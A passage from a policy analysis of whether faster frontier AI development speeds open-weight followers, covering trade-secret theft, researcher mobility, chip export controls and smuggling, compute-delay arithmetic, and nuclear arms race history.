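In the most prominent case, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took thousands of pages of confidential material. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and finding too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the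 Chinese government, as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

The other seven convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

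The case provides little evidence that theft has made open models more capable. In 2023, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models, and prosecutors said it planned to copy and improve Google's computing platform, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). But much of what he took concerned Google's own AI chips. Toner explains that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to a leading-edge factory to make them.

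A 2023 intrusion at OpenAI is more relevant to how developers train models. Toner says the attacker got into the company's internal communication channels and extracted information about how it develops its technology. A developer that is behind could use that kind of secret without new chips, but Toner does not say who received the information or whether it helped them.

### Whether a faster frontier gives leavers more to carry

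Someone who leaves a laboratory also knows about its unreleased work. Suppose a follower's models are four months behind the leader's public ones, and the leader keeps each model private for three months before release. A researcher who leaves the leader today then knows techniques seven months ahead of the follower's. Suppose also that it takes three months to change jobs and start contributing, about as long as Tencent took to announce Yao's appointment after he left OpenAI. If the follower advances at the leader's pace during those months, the researcher's knowledge is still four months ahead at the end of them.

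At the two frontier speeds used earlier, those four months amount to 8 or 12 points of progress. A departing researcher therefore takes more knowledge with them when the frontier moves faster, which supports the ratchet objection. Both figures are upper limits, because no single researcher knows everything that a large laboratory does, and the follower still needs the compute to use what it learns.

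How far ahead the leader is affects how many researchers leave. Sheehan and Zhuang note that Chinese companies can now offer researchers work at the forefront of AI, which was rare in China five or ten years ago. Researchers would find it harder to leave a leader that had pulled well ahead. If the leader sped up but followers kept pace, each departing researcher could take more knowledge with them, and no one would be more likely to stay.

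### What could narrow the channel

Labs can defend against this spread by keeping their techniques secret, and competition encourages them to do so, as it did with o1. But secrecy also makes each employee more valuable to a rival, because more of what the employee knows is unpublished.

To protect its lead, a laboratory can limit what any one person is able to pass on by dividing its staff into groups that do not share results. This slows its research. When one group finds that an idea fails, other groups working on related problems may each spend a month finding out the same thing. The laboratory might also lose researchers who prefer to work in the open.

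In the example above, a delay of seven months or more would make the researcher's knowledge worthless to a follower that kept pace. A one-year noncompete clause would be long enough, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce such clauses. If it did, the leaders would also find it harder to hire from one another, and the clauses would be difficult to enforce against someone who had moved to China.

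Visa rules are a less targeted way to influence where researchers work. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that the Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants.

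Keeping Chinese students and engineers out stops them from taking American techniques home, but it also gives Chinese developers more people to hire, and the leading developers would lose many researchers. Researchers with a degree from a Chinese university made up 15 percent of GPT-5's contributors, according to an Economist analysis cited in 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026) ("Washington Post: six in ten of the global AI elite come from China, as do the strongest papers"). The 凤凰网 piece summarises an article by Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study and wants Washington to lift its restrictions on Chinese graduate students.

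Restrictions also tend to fall on people who are less likely to know a frontier laboratory's secrets. CNA reports that elite researchers and founders may still be able to move across borders, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder.

Suspicion can drive away people who already know those secrets. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Some Chinese engineers also said customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices or those of people they knew.

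Toner recommends identifying individuals who should not have access to highly sensitive secrets and keeping track of those who do. She notes that state employment laws may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff this closely, and asks Congress to clarify the rules. This approach would hurt the leaders much less than restricting everyone from one country, but it would do little about what trusted employees remember when they leave.

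## Whether chip export controls stop followers from catching up

A developer that learns a technique from a paper, a rival's outputs or a new employee still needs chips to use it. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China, where most of the strongest open-weight models come from. These controls have probably slowed Chinese developers a good deal, but they have not put any level of capability permanently beyond their reach, because the computing power needed to reach a given level keeps falling.

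### What copying does not save

Copying helps least with the final training run, because a developer that knows exactly how a model was trained must still do all the computation. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would need 17 days to train K2.5, and 750 would need more than seven months.

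A follower also needs compute for experiments and for reinforcement learning on its own model's attempts. If it knows which idea works, it can skip the alternatives, but it still has to find settings that suit its own model and data.

Developers need chips to serve users as well as to train models. Generating a token requires about two operations per active weight, compared with six in training. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, so generating about 44 trillion tokens for users would take as much computing as the pretraining did. An open-weight developer can leave much of this work to hosting companies and to users with their own servers. A shortage of chips therefore gives developers a reason to publish weights, and export controls may encourage some of the releases that supporters of the controls worry about.

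### How the rules have changed

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire dates the controls to October 2022. That month, the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's 2020 A100. A year later, it adjusted the technical limits to close loopholes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024, the government extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

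The United States and its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from making anything denser than a 5-nanometre-class chip until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the Taiwanese process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

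The United States then loosened the rules for the H200, a fairly powerful Nvidia chip that is similar to the H100 but has faster memory. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began reviewing license applications case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

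*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments in August. The shipments had stopped by mid-November. According to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia told investors it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but did not explain the halt. Beijing had itself restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

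The same article says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, and that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would come to only $4,000 per chip, a tenth of the price Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's newer B300. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips as sales that quarter, or the stockpile may be smaller. But even 10,000 H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, could train another Kimi K2.5 in under three weeks.

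### Smuggled chips and rented ones

*No Red Flags*, written for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up in China. Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures.

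Many of those servers contain ordinary processors, which are legal to sell. But servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and the analysts think only AI servers are that expensive. They estimate that the trade visible in public statistics is worth at least $11 billion in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells data on chip shipments, and price is only indirect evidence of what a server contains. Prosecutors have also brought criminal cases. In one cited by Anthropic, federal prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

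A company that cannot import chips can rent them abroad, because the controls originally covered chip sales but not remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) describes concern that subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences after May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on global chip sales. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that such sales had required licences since 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

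The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s.

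Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company.

Staying under the limit would make training slow, since 750 H100s would need seven months to train a model like K2.5. A company could rent from several unconnected data centres, but training one model across them is difficult. The rules still have a large gap, because Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

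### How large the shortage is

According to Anthropic's policy paper, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire reached those figures by comparing the two companies' published plans, using a case deliberately generous to Huawei in which it makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes half as many chips and produces just under 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027.

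Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, with less than 4 percent of the computing power. Memory is the main bottleneck. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei is only one source of China's compute. The table shows several sources in H100 equivalents. The figure for smuggled chips is based on an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and the chip's share of the server's power.

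| Supply | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, all years | about 1 million |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 |
| Nvidia's production in 2026 | 23 million |

Newer Nvidia chips do more computing per watt, so the smuggled total may be higher. If SemiAnalysis is right, smuggling has given China at least as much computing power as Huawei will produce this year, and comparing Nvidia's output with Huawei's alone exaggerates China's shortage. Even so, all the Chinese supplies in the table total about a tenth of what Nvidia will make in 2026.

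Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI says the gap is even wider for OpenAI. But MiniMax and Zhipu are small, and Alibaba and ByteDance can afford to spend far more.

Chinese executives say they are short of chips. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Executives who want to buy chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but their companies' heavy use of smuggled and rented chips suggests that the shortage is real.

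### How long a tenfold shortage lasts

A shortage delays a follower because it has to wait for better algorithms to bring the cost of a given capability within its budget. If the follower's compute stays the same:

delay in years = log(shortage) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute will match the leader's present level in 25 months (log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years). If distillation also cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of four, the follower has to make up only a 2.5-fold gap, which takes ten months.

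A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance is close to a published estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that this compute halved about every eight months across models released from 2012 to 2023, or a 2.8-fold fall each year. At that rate, the two delays are 27 and 11 months. The confidence interval for the halving time is wide, at 5 to 14 months, so the delay without distillation could be from 17 to 47 months.

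More recent evidence is consistent with this estimate. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier, which implies that efficiency improved slightly more slowly at that company. But the estimate uses models only up to 2023, so it leaves out reasoning, which Epoch AI says raised efficiency much more than most innovations. If efficiency is improving faster than estimated, the delays would be shorter.

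These delays are much longer than the observed lag of four to six months on public tests, or about eight on private ones. The main reason is probably that followers' compute has been growing. McGuire reports that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If a follower's compute grows too, the logarithm of its yearly growth joins the bottom of the formula:

| Growth of the follower's compute | Delay without distillation | Delay if distillation saves fourfold |
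|---|---|---|
| None | 27 months | 11 months |
| Twofold a year | 16 months | 6 months |
| 4.2-fold a year, like the frontier | 11 months | 4 months |

The last figure matches Epoch AI's average lag, but the match is partly luck, as it was in the similar calculation from Pilz and colleagues' figures. The tenfold gap in spending covers experiments and serving models as well as training. Followers may also concentrate a larger share of their compute on their best model, and they may do better on public tests than in practice. The table still shows that the observed lag is compatible with a severe chip shortage, as long as the followers' supply keeps growing.

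This is why controls delay followers more than they block them. Even a follower whose compute never grew would eventually reach today's frontier, but it would take longer to reach each new level. If the leader's compute grew 4.2-fold in a year while the follower's stood still, a tenfold shortage would become 42-fold and the delay would rise from 27 months to 43. A complete freeze would have the same effect as the ceiling on followers' growth discussed earlier, but nothing in the record of smuggling and renting suggests that the controls have come close to a freeze.

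The controls also cause only part of the shortage. Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to buy enough chips. But McGuire argues that big Chinese cloud companies spend little mainly because they cannot get chips in large quantities. If a follower would have a third of the leader's compute without controls, instead of a tenth, the controls would account for a 3.3-fold shortage. That would set the follower back 14 months if its compute stays fixed, or six months if its compute grows as fast as the frontier's.

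### Whether the leaders can advance without being followed

Amodei and Anthropic see the controls as a way for American companies to advance without rivals matching each advance a few months later. Based on the figures above, tighter controls could plausibly achieve part of this goal. Anthropic also expects them to weaken distillation, since a follower needs a minimum amount of compute to train on the outputs it collects.

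Some critics respond that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that this closes the gap. Some innovations, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models), save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so the richest companies benefit most. But even if the gap stays the same, a chip shortage can raise the capability level that open models reach. If it leads DeepSeek to invent and publish a way to train models with less compute, that helps every open developer.

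Critics also argue that the controls are helping China build up its own chip industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Bernstein analysts cited by Tom's Hardware estimate that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI processors could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent, partly because of American restrictions and partly because China is pushing companies to buy domestic chips.

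Fast memory may limit China's supply of AI chips more than factory capacity does. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of AI processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. Those processors are much less useful without fast memory, and Chinese memory production is growing from a small base. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte should grow from threefold now to ninefold by then. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

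China's behaviour gives the critics some support. McGuire thought its refusal of an earlier, weaker Nvidia chip was almost certainly a bargaining tactic. But its decision to hold back large imports of the far better H200 suggests that it is willing to accept a shortage now to develop its own suppliers. American controls did not create that ambition, since Anthropic notes that China launched major programmes to support its chip industry years before the controls began. The controls will most likely hold Chinese developers back for the rest of this decade and become less effective after that.

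### Open developers outside China

Chip controls do not restrict American open-weight developers, so they cannot push the open level below that of the best non-Chinese open model. By Raschka's count, in early December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was about 175 days behind. If every Chinese open model had disappeared that week, the open level would have fallen back by less than three months.

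Over a longer period the effect could be larger, because American open developers learn from Chinese models and might have progressed more slowly without them. It could also be smaller if American companies filled the gap with stronger open models. The November rule did not limit such releases. It formally removed a Biden-era export category for AI model weights, as Morrison Foerster reports, and the new restrictions cover chips and how companies make and use them.

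### If AI does the research

A company with ten times as much compute can run ten times as many AI systems that do research, along with the experiments they propose, so more chips can also help it develop more new ideas. Anthropic expects this to give the leaders a durable lead. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains from such systems so far as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It thought that this would probably change within a few years, and that the gains could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

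Whether AI-run research makes chips more decisive depends on how well the leaders keep its results secret. Suppose it makes the compute needed for a given capability fall tenfold a year instead of 2.8-fold. If everyone learns the new methods, a follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute and adds none reaches the leader's present level in 12 months instead of 27, so the shortage of chips matters less. If the leader keeps the methods to itself, the follower's efficiency still improves 2.8-fold a year. After one year it is another 3.5-fold behind, which adds about 15 months to its delay.

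An improvement made of thousands of small adjustments would be much easier to keep secret than one that can be described in a sentence. AI systems that can run experiments day and night may be especially good at finding the first kind.

Followers can also use the leaders' models for their own research, as Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already do. Like distillation, this uses computing power in the leaders' data centres, which chip export controls do not affect.

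## Whether rivalry drives the frontier, and what nuclear arms races show

Followers can learn from the leaders' announcements, models and staff, though a shortage of chips slows them down. But the ratchet objection also requires that the wish to stay ahead makes the leaders go faster than they would for customers and investors alone. Strategists and historians have debated a similar question about nuclear weapons since the 1960s, with much better records than AI companies provide.

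### The action-reaction theory

On September 18, 1967, US defense secretary Robert McNamara told a meeting of editors and publishers that the United States and the Soviet Union influenced each other's nuclear plans. He said a build-up by one would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever the two sides intended, and called this the action-reaction phenomenon. In *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon still considered the speech the best definition of the phenomenon.

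McNamara's main example was missile defence. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), if the United States built a heavy system to shoot down Soviet missiles, the Soviets would add enough missiles to cancel it out. Both countries would then have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

Caution could enlarge nuclear arsenals just as aggression could. In the published text of the speech, *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), McNamara argued that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case". He had gone further in private in December 1962, when he advised President Kennedy to buy twice the estimated requirement for nuclear forces. If each side aimed for twice the other's force, they could not both succeed unless neither had any weapons.

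George Rathjens of MIT, who had served on defence science panels, made a similar case in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*, a 1969 article in Scientific American. He wanted the two sides to break the chains of action and reaction, and thought they could do so only if they became less uncertain about each other's intentions and capabilities.

### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had already put the idea into mathematics. He was a Quaker who began the work while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out his two equations, which in words are:

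growth of A's arms = k × B's arms − a × A's arms + g

growth of B's arms = l × A's arms − b × B's arms + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's stock, and a and b measure how much the cost of its own weapons holds each country back. Richardson called g and h grievances, which cover any reason to arm that does not depend on the other side's stock.

The race settles down if ab is larger than kl, meaning that the cost of arms restrains the two countries more than their reactions to each other drive them. If kl is larger, the equations have no stable resting point, and two countries that both have grievances will arm faster and faster.

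Suppose that k and l are 0.2 a year, a and b are 0.4, and g and h are 10 weapons a year. Both countries settle at 50 weapons. If g, A's grievance, then rises to 16, A settles at 70 and B at 60. B ends up with ten more weapons although its own grievance is unchanged, much as in the ratchet objection, where a leader's ambition raises its followers' level. If k and l were 0.5 instead, the race would not settle. Starting from 50 weapons each and the original grievances, each country would at first add 15 weapons a year, and that rate would keep rising.

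Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduces his data, in which the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The model predicts that the total will grow faster as it gets larger. The points fall almost exactly on the predicted straight line, but there are only four of them.

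The more serious problem is identification, which also affects the time lag. Smith points out that two countries' military spending can grow in the same way because of their domestic arms industries, or because both are responding to a third country. Most surveys of later research have found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

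Richardson also considered countries that react to the gap between their stocks of arms. Such a race always settles, because the country that is ahead eases off. He thought this version inadequate because real arms races do occur, but it is a useful test for AI. A leader that only wanted to stay ahead should ease off when its lead is comfortable.

### What the superpowers did

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who had testified in favour of missile defence, attacked the action-reaction theory in his 1974 article *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* If exaggerated fears drove American building, American forecasts of what the Soviets would build should have been too high, but Wohlstetter found that they were too low.

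In a 1976 essay, which Zarate and Sokolski (2009) reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics*, he compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber forces, given to Congress by defense secretaries from 1962 onwards, with what the Soviets had deployed by 1972. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and the top of the range reached the true figure only nine times. For missile silos that the Soviets had not yet started, the forecasts averaged about a third of the number the Soviets later built.

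The American budget for strategic forces also fell, from $32.6 billion in fiscal 1952 to $7.7 billion in fiscal 1976, measured in 1976 dollars. Spending is an imperfect measure of how hard a country is racing, because in the 1970s the United States enlarged its arsenal cheaply by putting several warheads on each missile. American estimates of Soviet forces were also sometimes too high. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) finds that in the 1970s the United States seriously overestimated what Soviet land-based missiles could do.

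Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, argued against the theory when he told Congress in 1979 that Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, quote him and report finding no evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint. They also cite a case in which building led to cuts. The United States answered new Soviet missiles aimed at Europe with its own, and the two countries later agreed to eliminate the whole class. The study is not neutral, since it argues for modernizing American nuclear forces and relies partly on interviews with former officials.

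Brown's remark is less damaging to the theory than it sounds, because in Richardson's equations each country reacts to the other's whole stock, including weapons built long ago. In early 1967 the United States had more than three times as many intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles as the Soviet Union, which gave the Soviets a reason to keep building after the United States stopped adding launchers. In the example above, if A froze its stock at 70 when B had 30, B would keep building until it had 60.

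The theory is less able to explain what happened next. The Soviets passed the American total and, by Wohlstetter's account, went on to build 50 percent more, so something other than the American stock was probably driving their buildup.

### Pressures at home

A 1995 study for the Pentagon, cited by Trachtenberg and colleagues, concluded that the Soviets responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons they built depended mainly on their defence industry's need for steady production.

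Americans also had domestic reasons to build more weapons. McNamara complained of "strong pressure from many directions" to buy any weapon that worked, in far larger numbers than was prudent. By his figures, 400 warheads could have destroyed half of Soviet industry, and American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. He warned about missile defence but, in the same speech, announced a smaller system to defend against China. For an explanation, Krepon refers readers to a study of bureaucratic and domestic politics in the Johnson administration.

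The Pentagon's official history of the competition found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected any sweeping generalization about action and reaction. A limited version of the theory could still be true. If the 1995 study is right, the Soviets followed the leader's technology but decided for themselves how much to build. That study is the most relevant to AI because open models become more capable largely through new techniques.

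### What espionage gave the Soviet bomb programme

The Soviet Union also got some of America's nuclear work directly, through spies. At least three people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, passed information to Soviet agents: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Why spy?* (2015) that together they gave the Soviets a reasonably complete understanding of implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium until a runaway chain reaction starts.

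Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues where this information came from. He proposed promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and Soviet physicists then did the work independently, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995), which draws on David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. The physicists gained much the same advantage as a laboratory that hires someone who already knows which ideas fail.

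The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and much sooner than expected, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that Fuchs's spying alone saved the Soviets one to two years, according to the 1950 newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for the spies as a group. These estimates suggest that without spying, the Soviets would have needed five or six years after Hiroshima.

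Wellerstein thinks the saving is very hard to quantify because the Soviets did not entirely trust the information and repeated all the work. He adds that most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and that the Soviets had to work out most of that themselves.

The estimates also cover only what the spies contributed. The American project also gave Soviet leaders a reason to hurry, and this effect may have been larger. Holloway found that they knew a good deal about the American project but felt no urgency to speed up their own, even when the United States was about to test its first bomb. After Hiroshima they made their project a top priority. This fits Gwern's argument that America creates its own race, and it suggests that without an American bomb, the Soviet bomb would have been delayed by much more than two years.

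### How the hydrogen bomb compares

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off a far larger fusion explosion. Fuchs attended a conference on it at Los Alamos in 1946 and passed on what he knew, but American physicists did not find a fully workable design until 1951, a year after he confessed. The United States tested that design in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested an equivalent in November 1955, and historians generally think its physicists worked out the design largely by themselves.

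The lag was therefore three years, compared with four for the atomic bomb, even though the Soviets had no stolen plans for a working weapon. By then they had weapons designers with experience and factories producing nuclear material, which probably helped more than stolen plans would have. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but R1 followed o1 in a similar way.

The hydrogen bomb is also the best nuclear example of a follower pushing the leader to advance. The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly, and on January 31, 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession to spying, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) does not settle how much the spying influenced that order but finds that it definitely influenced a second one. As the ratchet objection describes, the United States advanced the frontier because a rival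 had caught up, partly by copying, and the rival then caught up again.

### What moves AI companies

In Richardson's terms, the first claim of the ratchet objection is that AI companies react strongly to their rivals. Customers, investors and scientific curiosity count as grievances, because they would still be reasons to advance if the rivals vanished. Companies decide privately how much to spend on the next model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the pace is due to each motive, though the public evidence points mostly to commercial motives.

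Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the leading companies as "in an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Karpf is a critic of the industry, but the company he discusses most, Anthropic, says it wants the frontier to advance more slowly. He notes that when Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic went public two months later in the largest share offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

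The leaders' closest rivals are other American companies. On the revised Intelligence Index in October 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by one point, and both were far ahead of the best open model. The leaders could have slowed down if they had cared only about staying ahead of open models, but by December new closed models had widened the gap with open ones. This is consistent with competition between the leaders, though a few weeks are weak evidence because companies plan their models many months ahead.

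The 2024 speed-up is hard to attribute to China, because OpenAI released o1 before any Chinese company had a comparable reasoning model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B may have added some pressure that summer, but OpenAI must have begun the research for o1 well before then.

Open models also give the leaders a commercial reason to hurry. If open developers take three years to match a closed model, its owner can charge high prices for most of that time, but if they take only four months, the owner soon needs a better model to justify those prices. Cheap Chinese rivals like those The Economist describes could therefore speed up a company that has no interest in a safety lead.

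Fear of China seems to affect AI development mainly through politics. Amodei writes in his September essay, as Karpf quotes it, that "commercial incentives" can spur a race to the bottom. According to Bauschard, Amodei also argues there that democracies can slow AI down only by as much as they lead China. Together, these arguments imply that commerce pushes companies forward while competition with China limits how far they can slow down. Opponents of AI regulation have also cited the Chinese threat to argue against new rules, and this may have let companies move faster.

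A rough calculation shows why the motive matters. In the earlier illustration, the frontier rose by 2 points a month and closed models reached a dangerous ability, 30 points away, in month 15. If the wish to beat China accounts for a tenth of that pace, closed models would reach the ability in month 16.7 without it. If rivalry of every kind accounts for half the pace, they would reach it in month 30 without any rivalry. Open models would be delayed by at most the same amounts, 1.7 months and 15 months.

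Nobody has measured how much of the frontier's speed comes from rivalry with China and how much from competition between American companies. But the evidence suggests that giving up the aim of beating China would slow the frontier much less than ending the domestic competition would. Even a safety-minded company like Anthropic adds to that competition, because it gives OpenAI and Google another strong rival at the frontier. So Amodei could be right that being ahead speeds up the field, even if China has little to do with it.

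### What a race does to caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how such competition affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

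A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Suppose that two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win by being less careful than the leader by slightly more than Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays whenever s is greater than Δ ÷ e, so the most care the leader can afford is:

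leader's care = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If the lead is 0.3 and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader's care is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises the leader's care to 0.6. The model therefore supports Amodei's argument that a larger lead leaves more room for caution, but reducing hostility between rivals can have the same effect without a larger lead. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that it grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

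The model assumes that every team wants to win, so it cannot show how much wanting to win speeds up progress. It also ends when the first team succeeds, so a follower has no time to copy the winner and publish the result.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Copying spreads AI much further than it spread nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American bomb design and still had to build reactors and processing plants, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model has the finished product. They still need chips, the nearest equivalent of plutonium, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Published weights are also available to everyone at once, while espionage helped one government.

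Nuclear arsenals can also shrink. In Richardson's equations, the cost of keeping weapons reduces each side's stock, and the superpowers eliminated a whole class of missiles by treaty. No treaty could eliminate published weights, and nothing else lowers the capability level of open models, so even a short period of racing can make a capability available early and keep it available. On these two points, the ratchet is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

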